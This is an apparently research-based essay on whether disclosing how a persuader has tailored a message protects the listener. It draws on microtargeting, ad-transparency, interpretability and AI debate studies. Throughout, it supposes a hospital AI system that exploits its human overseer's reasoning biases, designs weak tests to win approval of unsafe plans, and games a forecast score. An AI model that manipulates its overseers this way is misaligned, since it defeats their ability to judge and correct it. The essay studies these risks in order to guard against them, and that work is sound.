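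Matching an ad's style to a reader's personality does not improve the evidence in it, so it seems a reader should discount the whole advantage. Across the three studies, the pop-up removed on average about 0.04 of the 0.18 points that matching had added, or just under a quarter. The campaign card removed about half of the chatbot's effect, although the two measures are very different. The pop-up estimate is also imprecise. In the third study alone, the confidence interval for the share removed runs from almost nothing to nearly three quarters.

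The design may have hidden some of the pop-up's effect. The researchers told participants that it would appear on some of the targeted ads but not all. A suspicious reader could have given lower ratings to ads without the pop-up too, which would shrink the measured difference. This could not happen in a pilot with 565 people, because only one group ever saw the pop-up. That group's ratings were slightly lower than the other group's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the pilot had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers were looking for.

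### What the ratings measured

The participants rated how persuasive they found each ad, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's political views changed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings like these and people's attitudes or intentions. But Carrella and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate about whether the messages people call persuasive are the ones that persuade them.

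A person giving this kind of rating may also have nothing to correct, since if she likes an ad's style, she may still like it after learning why it suits her. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may even have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad was right for them. Someone could also rate an ad the same with and without the pop-up, but give its argument less weight when deciding how to vote. The ratings can't show whether anyone did this.

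Participants who wanted to correct for the matching also lacked the information to do so. From the second study on, they knew that a browser extension had compared the ad's text with their answers to a personality questionnaire. But the pop-up did not identify the trait, openness, or show how much difference a match usually makes. A reader who guessed a whole point on the scale would have corrected by more than five times the right amount.

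### Recognising an ad aimed at oneself

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people received some of the information that the pop-up left out. In the first, 284 women in the UK, aged 18 to 40, saw ten ads for beauty products. Five were aimed at extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five at introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". The women knew the advertisers were targeting different personality types, and they had to decide whether each ad was aimed at theirs. Guessing would have been right half the time.

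About half of the women first answered eight questions about their extraversion. They then saw whether they counted as extraverts or introverts, and how many of 100 random people were more or less extraverted than they were. They identified 90% of the ads correctly. The other women instead answered questions about how readily they use technology, saw those results, and identified 64% of the ads correctly.

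A second experiment, with 544 women, tested the parts of this exercise separately. Nobody saw her results until after she had judged the ads.

| What the women did first | Ads identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Read about extraversion and answered the questions on it | 83% |
| Read about extraversion | 72% |
| Read about using technology | 70% |
| Read about using technology and answered the questions on it | 67% |

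A description of extraversion hinted at the trait the advertisers were using, but it helped the women recognise the ads no more than a description of something irrelevant did. Answering questions about their own extraversion did help. Many of the women apparently knew enough about themselves to recognise the ads, but did not use that knowledge until they were prompted.

The exception was women who were only moderately extraverted. They did poorly without help, and the questions alone did not improve their accuracy. They seemed to need the result itself, perhaps because some of them did not think of themselves as extraverts, so an ad for extraverts did not seem aimed at them.

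An overseer would have the same difficulty with a system that has a more accurate picture of her than she has of herself. Suppose the hospital's system has correctly inferred that she is more cautious than she believes. If a notice only prompts her to think about her own character, she will watch for messages aimed at a bold person and overlook the ones aimed at her, so she would need to know what the system had inferred.

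This may be harder than the 90% figure suggests. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues scored each woman's answers against the questionnaire result they had just shown her. A woman who had read that she was an extravert could score well by picking the livelier slogans, even if the label was wrong. An overseer could similarly match messages to the system's description of her without learning whether that description was accurate.

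People may also recognise a targeted ad without resisting it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether the women who spotted more of the ads found them less appealing, and left that question to future research. The pop-up experiments give some reason to doubt that spotting the ads makes them less appealing, because the pop-up marked the matched ads and people's ratings of them hardly changed.

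### Telling people what the advertiser inferred

A more direct test would disclose the trait itself and then measure persuasion. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) came close in *An Audience of One*, which studied ads that people believed a marketer had chosen for them based on their online behavior. The ads did not name a trait, but people could infer what the marketer thought of them. Across four studies, people adjusted their views of themselves to match, and this affected how much they wanted to buy the product. This happened only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate.

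These changes also affected behaviour unrelated to the product. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* describes an experiment in which people who received a targeted ad for an environmentally friendly product were more likely than others to make an environmental donation. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers compare this with a classic study in which people who had donated were more likely to donate again if someone called them "charitable".

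A listener-model disclosure could therefore add to the influence it is meant to reveal. If the hospital's system truthfully tells the overseer that precedents reassure her, she may come to see herself as someone who relies on precedent, and rely on it more. The system's prediction that a precedent would raise her confidence by 25 points might then be too low.

People may also react against what they learn. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John had 449 people browse films online and then showed them an ad for an invented bookshop, in some cases with an explanation of why they were seeing it. In a similar experiment, 348 people filled in a short profile and later saw an ad for an art gallery. Participants in both experiments rated their interest from 1 to 7.

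| Explanation beside the ad | Interest in the bookshop | Interest in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.96 |
| Based on clicks on the same website | 3.56 | Not tested |
| Based on clicks on another website | 2.83 | Not tested |
| Based on what the person had stated | Not tested | 3.10 |
| Based on what the company had inferred | Not tested | 2.52 |

Explanations that mentioned tracking on another website or inferred traits lowered interest. The other two explanations made no significant difference compared with giving none. Kim and colleagues argue that people expect companies to follow everyday social norms. A person who tells two friends about her diet may still object if they discuss it with each other, and she may also object if a friend guesses at it without being told.

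Everyone in each experiment saw the same ad, and in separate tests the explanations did not significantly change how well people expected an ad to fit their needs. The drop in interest was therefore a reaction to how the company had obtained its information. A company's methods may be a good reason to avoid it, but they are not evidence that its books are worse. Similarly, the overseer might reject a sound plan because she resented the system's conclusions about her.

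An explanation can also help the advertiser. In later experiments, Kim and colleagues found that disclosing an acceptable practice made ads more effective on a platform people trusted. The experiments included field tests that measured clicks on a loyalty programme's website.

These results may help explain why Carrella's pop-up did so little. The participants knew the information about them came from questionnaires they had filled in on the platform that recruited them for the study. Carrella and colleagues suggest this made the targeting more acceptable. An overseer would probably react more strongly, because a system with better information about her than she has herself must have inferred things she never told it.

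### What advertisers have disclosed in practice

Facebook has explained its ads for years through a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" and a page listing what it has inferred about each user. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues checked both in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They collected 26,173 ads and the accompanying explanations from 35 users. They also bought ads aimed at those users to compare Facebook's explanations with the targeting criteria they had chosen.

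Facebook's explanations revealed at most one of those criteria, no matter how many the researchers had used. Some suggested that the advertiser might have chosen a criterion it had never selected. The page of inferences left out information Facebook had obtained from data brokers, and often did not show what a user had done to prompt an inference.

Facebook's explanations appeared to mention only the targeting criterion that applied to the most people. An advertiser targeting people with a rare and sensitive characteristic could hide this by adding a second criterion that nearly everyone met, because the explanation would then mention only the second one. The explanation would be true, but it would itself be selected evidence, and the user would learn almost nothing about why she was seeing the ad.

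Facebook's explanations may have changed since then, but its parent company, Meta, has also moved towards letting AI find the audience for an ad. Even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria would leave out whatever the AI had learned about the person who saw it. Companies also have a disincentive to reveal practices that people find unsavoury, as Leslie John, one of the researchers on the bookshop experiment, told The Intercept.

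European law now requires more for political ads. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the idea for their campaign card from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to the European Commission, the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, and a political ad must carry a clear label that indicates, for example, who paid for it and how much it cost. Advertisers who use personal data to target an ad must also explain the main criteria and logic behind the targeting. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* adds that, under the deal EU negotiators reached, advertisers may use such data online only if they collected it from the person herself, with her explicit consent.

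A voter who reads this explanation should learn more than Carrella's participants did, including which of her characteristics made her a target, but she would not learn how much the advertiser expected the match to affect her. Because she must have agreed to the use of her data, the explanation may describe the kind of practice that Kim's participants did not mind, so it might not make the ad less effective.

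Google and Meta announced that they would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules applied in full, citing legal and practical difficulties. As a result, the rules have had little testing on the largest platforms.

### How much fitting a message adds

All these disclosures matter less if fitting a message to a person hardly changes its effect. Simchon and colleagues, whose experiments preceded Carrella's, describe the effects of matching as "rather small". They estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lift an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. Stafford reanalysed their data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and found that the ads differed in persuasiveness far more than matching could explain, and that people differed even more in how persuasive they found ads in general.

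*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Some models received each person's initial opinion and reasons for it. The researchers trained others on this information plus nine personal facts, such as age, gender and party. In a third method, a separate model used all this information to pick the reply it predicted would persuade the person most.

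On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a shift of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. No personalisation method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that used moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, produced a shift of less than 8.3 points.

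If these figures apply to the hospital's system, a notice that it had fitted its message to the overseer would concern about a twentieth of its influence. Even if she corrected perfectly for the fitting, she would still face the rest of that influence, which would have worked on anyone. The notice could also distract her from the bigger problem of inaccurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

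Other research suggests larger effects. Carrella and colleagues cite a review of about 700 experiments in which tailoring a message had a correlation of about 0.2 with attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They also cite an experiment in which people who debated GPT-4, when it had information about them, had 81.7% higher odds of changing their minds than people who debated a human. GPT-4's advantage was much smaller without that information.

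The figure of 0.43 points may also understate how much fitting a message to the listener can increase persuasion. Even the models without personal information could respond to what a person wrote, over conversations that averaged seven turns. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured only the added effect of some fairly basic information. A system that had worked with the same overseer for a year could draw on hundreds of her decisions.

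### What could change with a stronger system

Suppose the hospital's system can choose among ten arguments for its plan, each of which justifies a 10-point rise in the overseer's confidence. She overrates some and underrates others, and her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. An argument picked at random would raise her confidence by 10 points on average. If the system could predict her errors perfectly and picked the argument she would overrate most, it would raise her confidence by about 25 points, 15 of them unwarranted.

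The size of the unwarranted shift depends on how well the system predicts her errors and how many arguments it can choose from:

| Correlation between predicted and actual errors | Average unwarranted shift, ten arguments | Average unwarranted shift, 100 arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 1 | 15 points | 25 points |

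It also depends on how much her errors vary from one argument to another. If their standard deviation were 2 points instead of 10, every figure in the table would be a fifth as large.

In this model, the small average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found has two possible explanations. People may differ little in how they respond to the same argument, which is the researchers' interpretation. A stronger system would then gain little from understanding a person better. Or people may differ a lot, but the AI models of 2025 predicted those differences badly. If their predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 with people's actual errors, perfect predictions would multiply the gain by ten, to about 4 points. If the correlation was already 0.5, perfect predictions would only double the gain. We can't tell which explanation is right from the average effect alone.

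It is also unclear whether campaigners could supply these figures for their own messages. Stafford describes research by David Broockman and colleagues in which political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which ads would be most persuasive. An AI system might predict better, and the overseer could compare its past predictions with her reactions. She would have to get those predictions from the system's own reports or from researchers who can examine the system's internals to read its model of her.

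Even with all these figures, she would need to know what the system was trying to achieve when it fitted the message. Suppose she tends to skim tables, so a table of test results that justifies a 10-point rise moves her by only 2 points. If the system knows this and explains the results in plain sentences, she may move by the full 10. Fitting the message has made her belief more accurate, and a pop-up about tailoring would give her a reason to reject a correction she should keep. If the system instead chose whichever wording would move her furthest, she should keep less of the rise, but the pop-up would read the same as in the first case.

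## Disclosing the persuader's whole model of the listener, with a chatbot dashboard

If the overseer is told only that the hospital's system has tailored its message to her, she still has to guess what the system has inferred about her. The system could show her those inferences instead. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a prototype chatbot dashboard that did this, displaying the chatbot's running estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class beside the chat window. The researchers worried that, without users noticing, chatbots might tell people what they probably want to hear or give worse answers to those who seem less educated.

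Their chatbot ran on Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Chen and colleagues read these numbers with linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and pick a category from the total. They set the weights by training the probes on conversations in which language models played users with known traits.

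A probe can correctly guess someone's class from the activations even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers shifted the activations towards the pattern for a different kind of user and asked the same questions again, and the answers changed. When a user asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested direct flights if the researchers had set its representation of the user's class to high, and connecting flights if they had set it to low.

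Nineteen people tried the dashboard, which updated as they chatted and let them override what it showed. They liked seeing the chatbot's model of them and felt more in control, and the display helped them spot biased answers. But the study tested a design and did not measure whether the dashboard helped anyone resist persuasion or form more accurate beliefs.

### Reading more of what a model believes

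Researchers have since tried to read more than four fixed traits. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a second language model to answer plain-language questions about the first one's activations. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user. The researchers worry, for example, that an assistant that infers a user is paranoid can reinforce unfounded fears. They report that their decoder does better than asking the model what it believes. That matters for the overseer because a system optimizing for her approval could give false answers when asked.

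*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that both reads and rewrites these beliefs. The researchers gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 traits such as education, gender and trust in AI. They then asked a second copy of the model the same questions, but replaced the conversation with a list of 128 numbers compressed from the first copy's activations. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first, so the 128 numbers had to encode what the model believed about the user.

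In Llama 3.1, one of the three models tested, editing the 128 numbers changed the model's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the full activations and 13% for a random edit. The gap was smaller in the other two models. Changing the model's estimate of a user's intentions also changed whether it refused a harmful request, even though the wording stayed the same.

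Holmov and colleagues compared their method with probes trained on prompts where an added sentence reveals a trait of the user. Those probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where their method scored between 0.66 and 0.68. The role-played conversations used for the 2024 dashboard were probably more natural than those prompts, but they were still staged, so the dashboard's readings may be less reliable for real users than testing suggested.

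The new method has a weakness too, because it learns to reproduce the model's answers to questions about the user. If those answers were false, the 128 numbers could reproduce them. The refusal result is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the edited beliefs affected the model's behavior as well as its reports about the user.

Even a dashboard that accurately reports the chatbot's model of a user might leave out what the overseer most needs to know. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, points out that an AI system loses a user's trust if it makes a claim she finds unbelievable, so it needs a strong model of what she already believes to keep up a deception. Age and class are poor substitutes for such a model. Trust in AI, one of Holmov's 13 traits, comes closer, but a dashboard showing "trust in AI: high" would not show how many points a particular sentence would add to her confidence.

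### A chatbot that could sense its listener

If the hospital's system could also measure the overseer's pulse, it would know things about her that she could not easily report. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot this kind of information. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors, and each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or the cost of living. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size with each reply, along with instructions to infer how they were feeling, adapt to it and not mention the signals.

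Participants first had two conversations, one with sensing and one without, and did not know about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had two more conversations, again one with sensing and one without.

| Measure | Without sensing | With sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness before disclosure (1 to 7) | 2.33 | 3.75 |
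| Conversations that moved people towards the chatbot, before and after disclosure combined | 12 of 46 (26%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |

While the sensing was secret, it made the chatbot seem 1.42 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After disclosure, ratings fell overall and that advantage shrank to 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant. Sensing also moved people's opinions an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot on a seven-point scale across all four conversations (0.06 to 1.07), but Wei and colleagues found no sign that the movement was smaller in the second half.

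Disclosure seems to have lowered people's opinion of the chatbot without reducing its influence, but the evidence is weak. Disclosure always came halfway through, because people could not forget what they had learned, so the lower ratings might be an effect of order. People may have become bored or harder to impress, or picked less interesting topics for the later conversations. However, ratings dropped suddenly at disclosure, with no steady decline before it, which fits an effect of disclosure better than gradual boredom. As for influence, 24 people are too few to rule out a real fall in the chatbot's effect on opinions. The estimate of 0.57 points also combines both halves, so it does not establish how much the secret sensing alone changed minds.

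It is also unclear whether the chatbot understood anyone better. With sensing on, it received both the measurements and instructions to adapt, and its style changed. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. People may simply have found statements more convincing than questions. Repeating the experiment with somebody else's heart rate given to the chatbot would have helped to separate the two explanations.

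One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it" during the chat. Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that always shows when a system is using such data, a log of what it received, and a way to switch the sensing off completely. The off switch would help the overseer most, because if the system could not measure her pulse, she would not have to work out how much influence to subtract.

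### Claims she cannot check by looking inward

The 19 people who tried the dashboard could tell whether it was right about them because they knew their own age and education. The overseer would have no such check on the beliefs that give the system its advantage. If the dashboard displays "more easily reassured by precedent than she thinks" and she searches her memory and disagrees, the system may be wrong, or she may be making the mistake it describes.

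People are often wrong about what influences them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually all denied that it had mattered. If a dashboard had displayed "prefers the item on the right", it would have seemed wrong to them.

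She could also be too quick to believe a description. A vague one, such as "cautious, but open to good evidence", would seem accurate to almost anyone, and a system could use a flattering one to win her trust. Whether she recognizes herself in a description is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy. A description is easier to test if it implies a specific prediction, such as how many points a precedent will add to her confidence.

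### Errors that survive disclosure

Even if the dashboard is complete and accurate and the overseer believes it, she may still make the errors it describes, just as a person who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer. Wilson and Brekke list control over one's response among the conditions for correcting an error, and information does not supply that control.

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) work out what a persuader can gain from a listener's reasoning error when it understands that error. They start from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, but their listener draws the wrong conclusion from the test result. For many well-known errors, the belief she ends up with depends only on her prior belief and the belief a correct reasoner would now hold. The persuader can therefore pick the belief that would make her act, find the correct belief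 that she would distort into it, and design a test that justifies only the correct one.

One such error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how likely something was before the evidence arrived. In de Clippel and Zhang's formula, the listener raises the starting odds to a power *α* less than 1, then multiplies the result by the likelihood ratio. The closer *α* is to 0, the more she treats every plan as if it had started at even odds.

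The table applies this to the hospital system's earlier test. As before, 40% of plans are safe, and the overseer approves a plan once she is 60% confident that it is safe. The test passes every safe plan and as many unsafe ones as it can while still raising her confidence to 60%.

| Weight on the starting odds (*α*) | Unsafe plans that pass | Plans she approves | Approved plans that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
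| 1 (correct) | 44% | 67% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 73% | 45% |
| Almost 0 | 67% | 80% | 50% |

In the last row, she believes a plan that passed is 60% likely to be safe, but the correct figure is 50%. Although she knows everything about the test, she ends up worse off than if she had approved nothing. In the extreme case, a test that passes every plan would move her from 40% to 50%, because she would abandon her initial estimate in response to a meaningless result.

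If the system disclosed this error and she corrected half of it, she might move from the last row of the table to the middle one. The system would then redesign its test around the remaining error.

Some errors protect the listener. Suppose the overseer moves only half as far as the evidence justifies. A pass then has to justify 80% confidence that a plan is safe to bring her to 60%, so the system's test can pass only one in six unsafe plans. She approves half of all plans, and only 20% of those are unsafe. If she moved only a third of the way, the system would have to run a perfect test. Below a third, no test could persuade her, and she would reject every plan, including the safe ones. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a shopper's bias against a product makes her better off, up to a point, because the seller recommends the product only when it suits her better.

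So if the system told the overseer that she reacts too little to evidence and she overcame the habit, she could end up worse off. The system would return to the weaker test, and the share of approved plans that were unsafe would rise from 20% to 40%. Halving every shift left her total error unchanged when the system's two conversations were fixed in advance, but here it helps her because the system has to provide better evidence to get her approval.

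De Clippel and Zhang also prove that, for a broad class of errors, no error helps the persuader more than another in every situation. Correct reasoning, too, is sometimes easier to exploit than a given error and sometimes harder. So a dashboard that listed the overseer's errors would not show her which ones to fix.

The overseer's best protection may be the system's uncertainty about how accurately she reasons. To be certain of persuading her, the system has to offer stronger evidence than she may need. If the hospital's system allowed for her being up to 5 percentage points too sceptical, a pass would have to justify 65% confidence that the plan is safe. If she in fact reasons correctly, the share of approved plans that were unsafe would fall from 40% to 35%.

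That protection may not last. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a persuader that starts out not knowing how much its listener under-reacts to evidence, and learns this only from her decisions. If its evidence is stronger than necessary, it loses a little each time. If the evidence is too weak, it loses her approval. Its best strategy is therefore to start with strong evidence and weaken it in small steps until she refuses, then repeat this with much smaller steps. The total loss from not knowing her error at the start grows extremely slowly, with the double logarithm of the number of decisions. If the formula held exactly, going from a thousand decisions to a million would raise that loss by only about a third.

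Pan and colleagues assume that her error stays the same, so their persuader would find it harder to learn the error of an overseer whose habits changed. But it needs only a record of what it showed her and what she decided, not a probe of her character or a heart-rate sensor. The hospital could keep the same record and estimate her error itself, which would give her one source of information about herself that did not depend on the system's honesty.

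A persuader can also exploit the timing of evidence. If the listener reasons correctly, a persuader that has committed to a plan for revealing information gains nothing by releasing it in stages. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that when the listener's updating is biased, the persuader can gain from staged release in several common settings. A list of the overseer's traits would not warn her that the persuader could exploit them through the order of a conversation.

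### Predictions that change the person they describe

Even a correct prediction, such as the 25 points the hospital's system expected from a precedent, may become wrong once the overseer sees it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a message would raise her confidence by 10 points, none of them justified, and that she subtracts whatever expected shift the system reports.

| Shift the system forecasts | Shift that actually happens | Does the forecast come true? |
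|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | No |
| 5 points | 5 points | Yes |
| 10 points | 0 points | No |

Only a forecast of 5 comes true, and it leaves her with an unwarranted shift of 5 points. A forecast of 10 removes the whole shift, so it is false. It describes only how far she would have moved if the system had disclosed nothing.

Changing how much she subtracts does not solve the problem. If she subtracted half of the forecast, the accurate forecast would be 6.7 points, and she would still be left with a shift of 6.7 points. An accurate forecast always equals the shift that remains after she subtracts. A forecast that was accurate and also removed the shift would have to be zero, but a forecast of zero gives her nothing to subtract.

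The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied this kind of feedback in 1954. They asked whether a published prediction could still be correct if people read it and responded, as when a forecast of a crop's price changes how much farmers plant. They showed that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within limits and people's response varies smoothly with what they read. To find it, the forecaster has to know that response and allow for it. In the example, that prediction is 5.

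Their condition can fail if the overseer corrects either fully or not at all, as many of Enke's participants did. Suppose she ignores any forecast below 6 points and disregards the whole message if the forecast is 6 or more. A forecast below 6 would then be followed by a 10-point shift, and a forecast of 6 or more by no shift, so no forecast from 0 to 10 would come true.

Grunberg and Modigliani studied whether a prediction could be correct, but the overseer wants to be free of the unwarranted shift, and in the example these aims conflict. If the hospital scored the system's disclosures by whether its forecasts came true, a forecast of 5 would get a perfect score while leaving half of the influence in place. A system trained on that score would learn to forecast 5, because the honest figure of 10 would score badly.

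Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, found a further difficulty with showing people predictions about themselves. In a 1960 article in the journal *Mind*, he imagined an observer who could predict a person's choice perfectly from the state of her brain. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would change, and the prediction would be based on a state it was no longer in. The observer might find a prediction that allowed for this change and would come true if she believed it. But its truth would depend on her believing it, so she would not be mistaken if she disbelieved it.

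The forecast of 5 has this property. If the overseer accepts it and subtracts 5 points, it comes true. If she ignores it, she moves by 10 points, and she was right not to believe it. MacKay's argument does not apply to the statement "without this disclosure, the message would have moved you 10 points", because nothing she does after hearing it can make it false.

The system should therefore tell the overseer how far her view would have moved if it had not disclosed its prediction. It would have to label this figure clearly as a counterfactual. If she mistook it for a forecast, she would find it wrong every time she used it properly, and might stop using it.

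She would still need technique disclosure to work out how much of the shift to keep. If the evidence justified 4 of the 10 points, subtracting all 10 would leave her 4 points too low.

The system predicts how far its message would move the overseer if she did not see the prediction, so nobody can check that prediction in a review where she has seen it. But the hospital could check the system's record over many reviews. The system would write its message and its prediction, and separate software would then decide at random whether to show her the prediction. The hospital could use the reviews in which she did not see it to measure how far such messages moved her. She would have no protection in those reviews, so the hospital might use practice plans that it already knew to be safe or unsafe, provided the system could not tell them from real ones.

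The right figure may also change over time. If she learns that precedents reassure her, she may become more careful with them, and next month the same message might move her by only 7 points even without a disclosure. Or she may come to see herself as the disclosure describes her, as people did in the experiments by Summers and colleagues, and the message might move her by 12 points. The system would have to predict how an overseer would react after hearing all its previous disclosures.

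The 2024 dashboard also let a user change the chatbot's estimate of her class, ask about Hawaii again and compare the answers. She therefore did not have to trust the chatbot's account of itself. Similarly, the overseer could ask the system to argue for the plan as it would to a colleague who distrusted precedents. Anything that appeared only in her own version might deserve scepticism, although it might also be an explanation that was clearer to her.

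The comparison would work only if changing one belief left the others unchanged. When Holmov and colleagues changed one of Llama 3.1's beliefs about a user, the model's answers about the other 12 traits also changed 37% of the time on average. The overseer might then be comparing her version of the message with one written for a person who differed from her in several ways, and she could not be sure which difference had changed the text.

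## Judging a stronger AI that may be arguing for the wrong answer

Few of the experiments so far had a correct answer to compare with people's beliefs. Researchers who study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, usually pick questions that have one, so they can count how often a listener ends up right.

One of their standard set-ups, called consultancy, puts a judge in a position close to the hospital overseer's. She must choose between two answers to a question about a text she can't read. She can question an adviser that has read the text, but the researchers have assigned it either the right or the wrong answer to defend, with equal chance. She knows which answer the adviser is defending and that it may be trying to mislead her, but not whether it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper, notes that a person deciding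 whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same situation.

The judge learns nothing from the adviser's recommendation alone, because it is wrong half the time. She can learn only from the evidence she gets out of the adviser and from any difference between how it defends right and wrong answers. In debate, the rival set-up, two advisers defend opposite answers before the same judge. She knows that one of them is wrong, and each can attack the other's case.

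### How often judges were right

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two set-ups using hard questions about science-fiction stories. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and judges. Advisers could show the judge short excerpts from the story, which the software marked as genuine. In some sessions, GPT-4 played the advisers.

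*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, with only AI advisers. To make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a model rated most persuasive. They also measured how well judges did without an adviser.

| Judges and advisers | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
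|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: human judges, human advisers | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael: human judges, GPT-4 advisers | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan: human judges, AI advisers | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan: AI judges, AI advisers | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, so they must have believed roughly 88% of the consultants who defended the right answer. The likelihood ratio for a convinced judge was therefore about 88 to 40, or 2.2, in favor of the consultant's answer. If she started from even odds, she should have been 69% confident in that answer.

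After human consultancies, judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they seem to have been more confident than that accuracy justified. They gave a probability for each answer, and the scoring rule penalised confident mistakes heavily and deducted a little for each extra round of questions. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average score was −1.24, and the deduction for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of that, so the judges' probabilities were no more useful than saying 50% every time. After human debates, the average was −0.89.

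In 2023, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to give it away. Khan's team found that this protection weakens as consultants become more persuasive, with AI judges becoming less accurate. A consultant who convinced the judge every time would leave her right exactly half the time. More persuasive debaters, however, made judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

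*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when judges could see everything the debaters could, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

Consultants in these experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time, which real advisers rarely do, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on judges' errors, also cites a critique of consultancy as a benchmark. Kenton's team therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on between 71% and 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were equally convinced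 whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of their being convinced was about 1. If the hospital's system were like this, the overseer could learn nothing about whether a particular plan was right from how persuaded she felt. She would do as well to look up how often the system's recommendations had been right.

### Results with stronger models

Newer experiments give less reason for confidence in human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue over questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as whether supersonic airliners ever operated commercially. The five experiments with people involved 507 judges. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and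 48.8% after.

The rise after debate is statistically significant but somewhat overstates debate's benefit. Those judges started below 50%, so they would have improved just by becoming unsure and guessing. Their final accuracy was about 9 points higher than that of judges who had a single consultant, and 8 points above random guessing. A weighted vote combining several people's answers did better, at 65.3% correct. The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 5.6 points in one comparison and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's by 6.3, although that fall could be due to chance.

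*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human judges were right more often after a debate (70.1% of the time) than after a consultancy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's solutions. The stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic then examined the solution and was free to agree with it. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic, in five pairings of strong and weak models.

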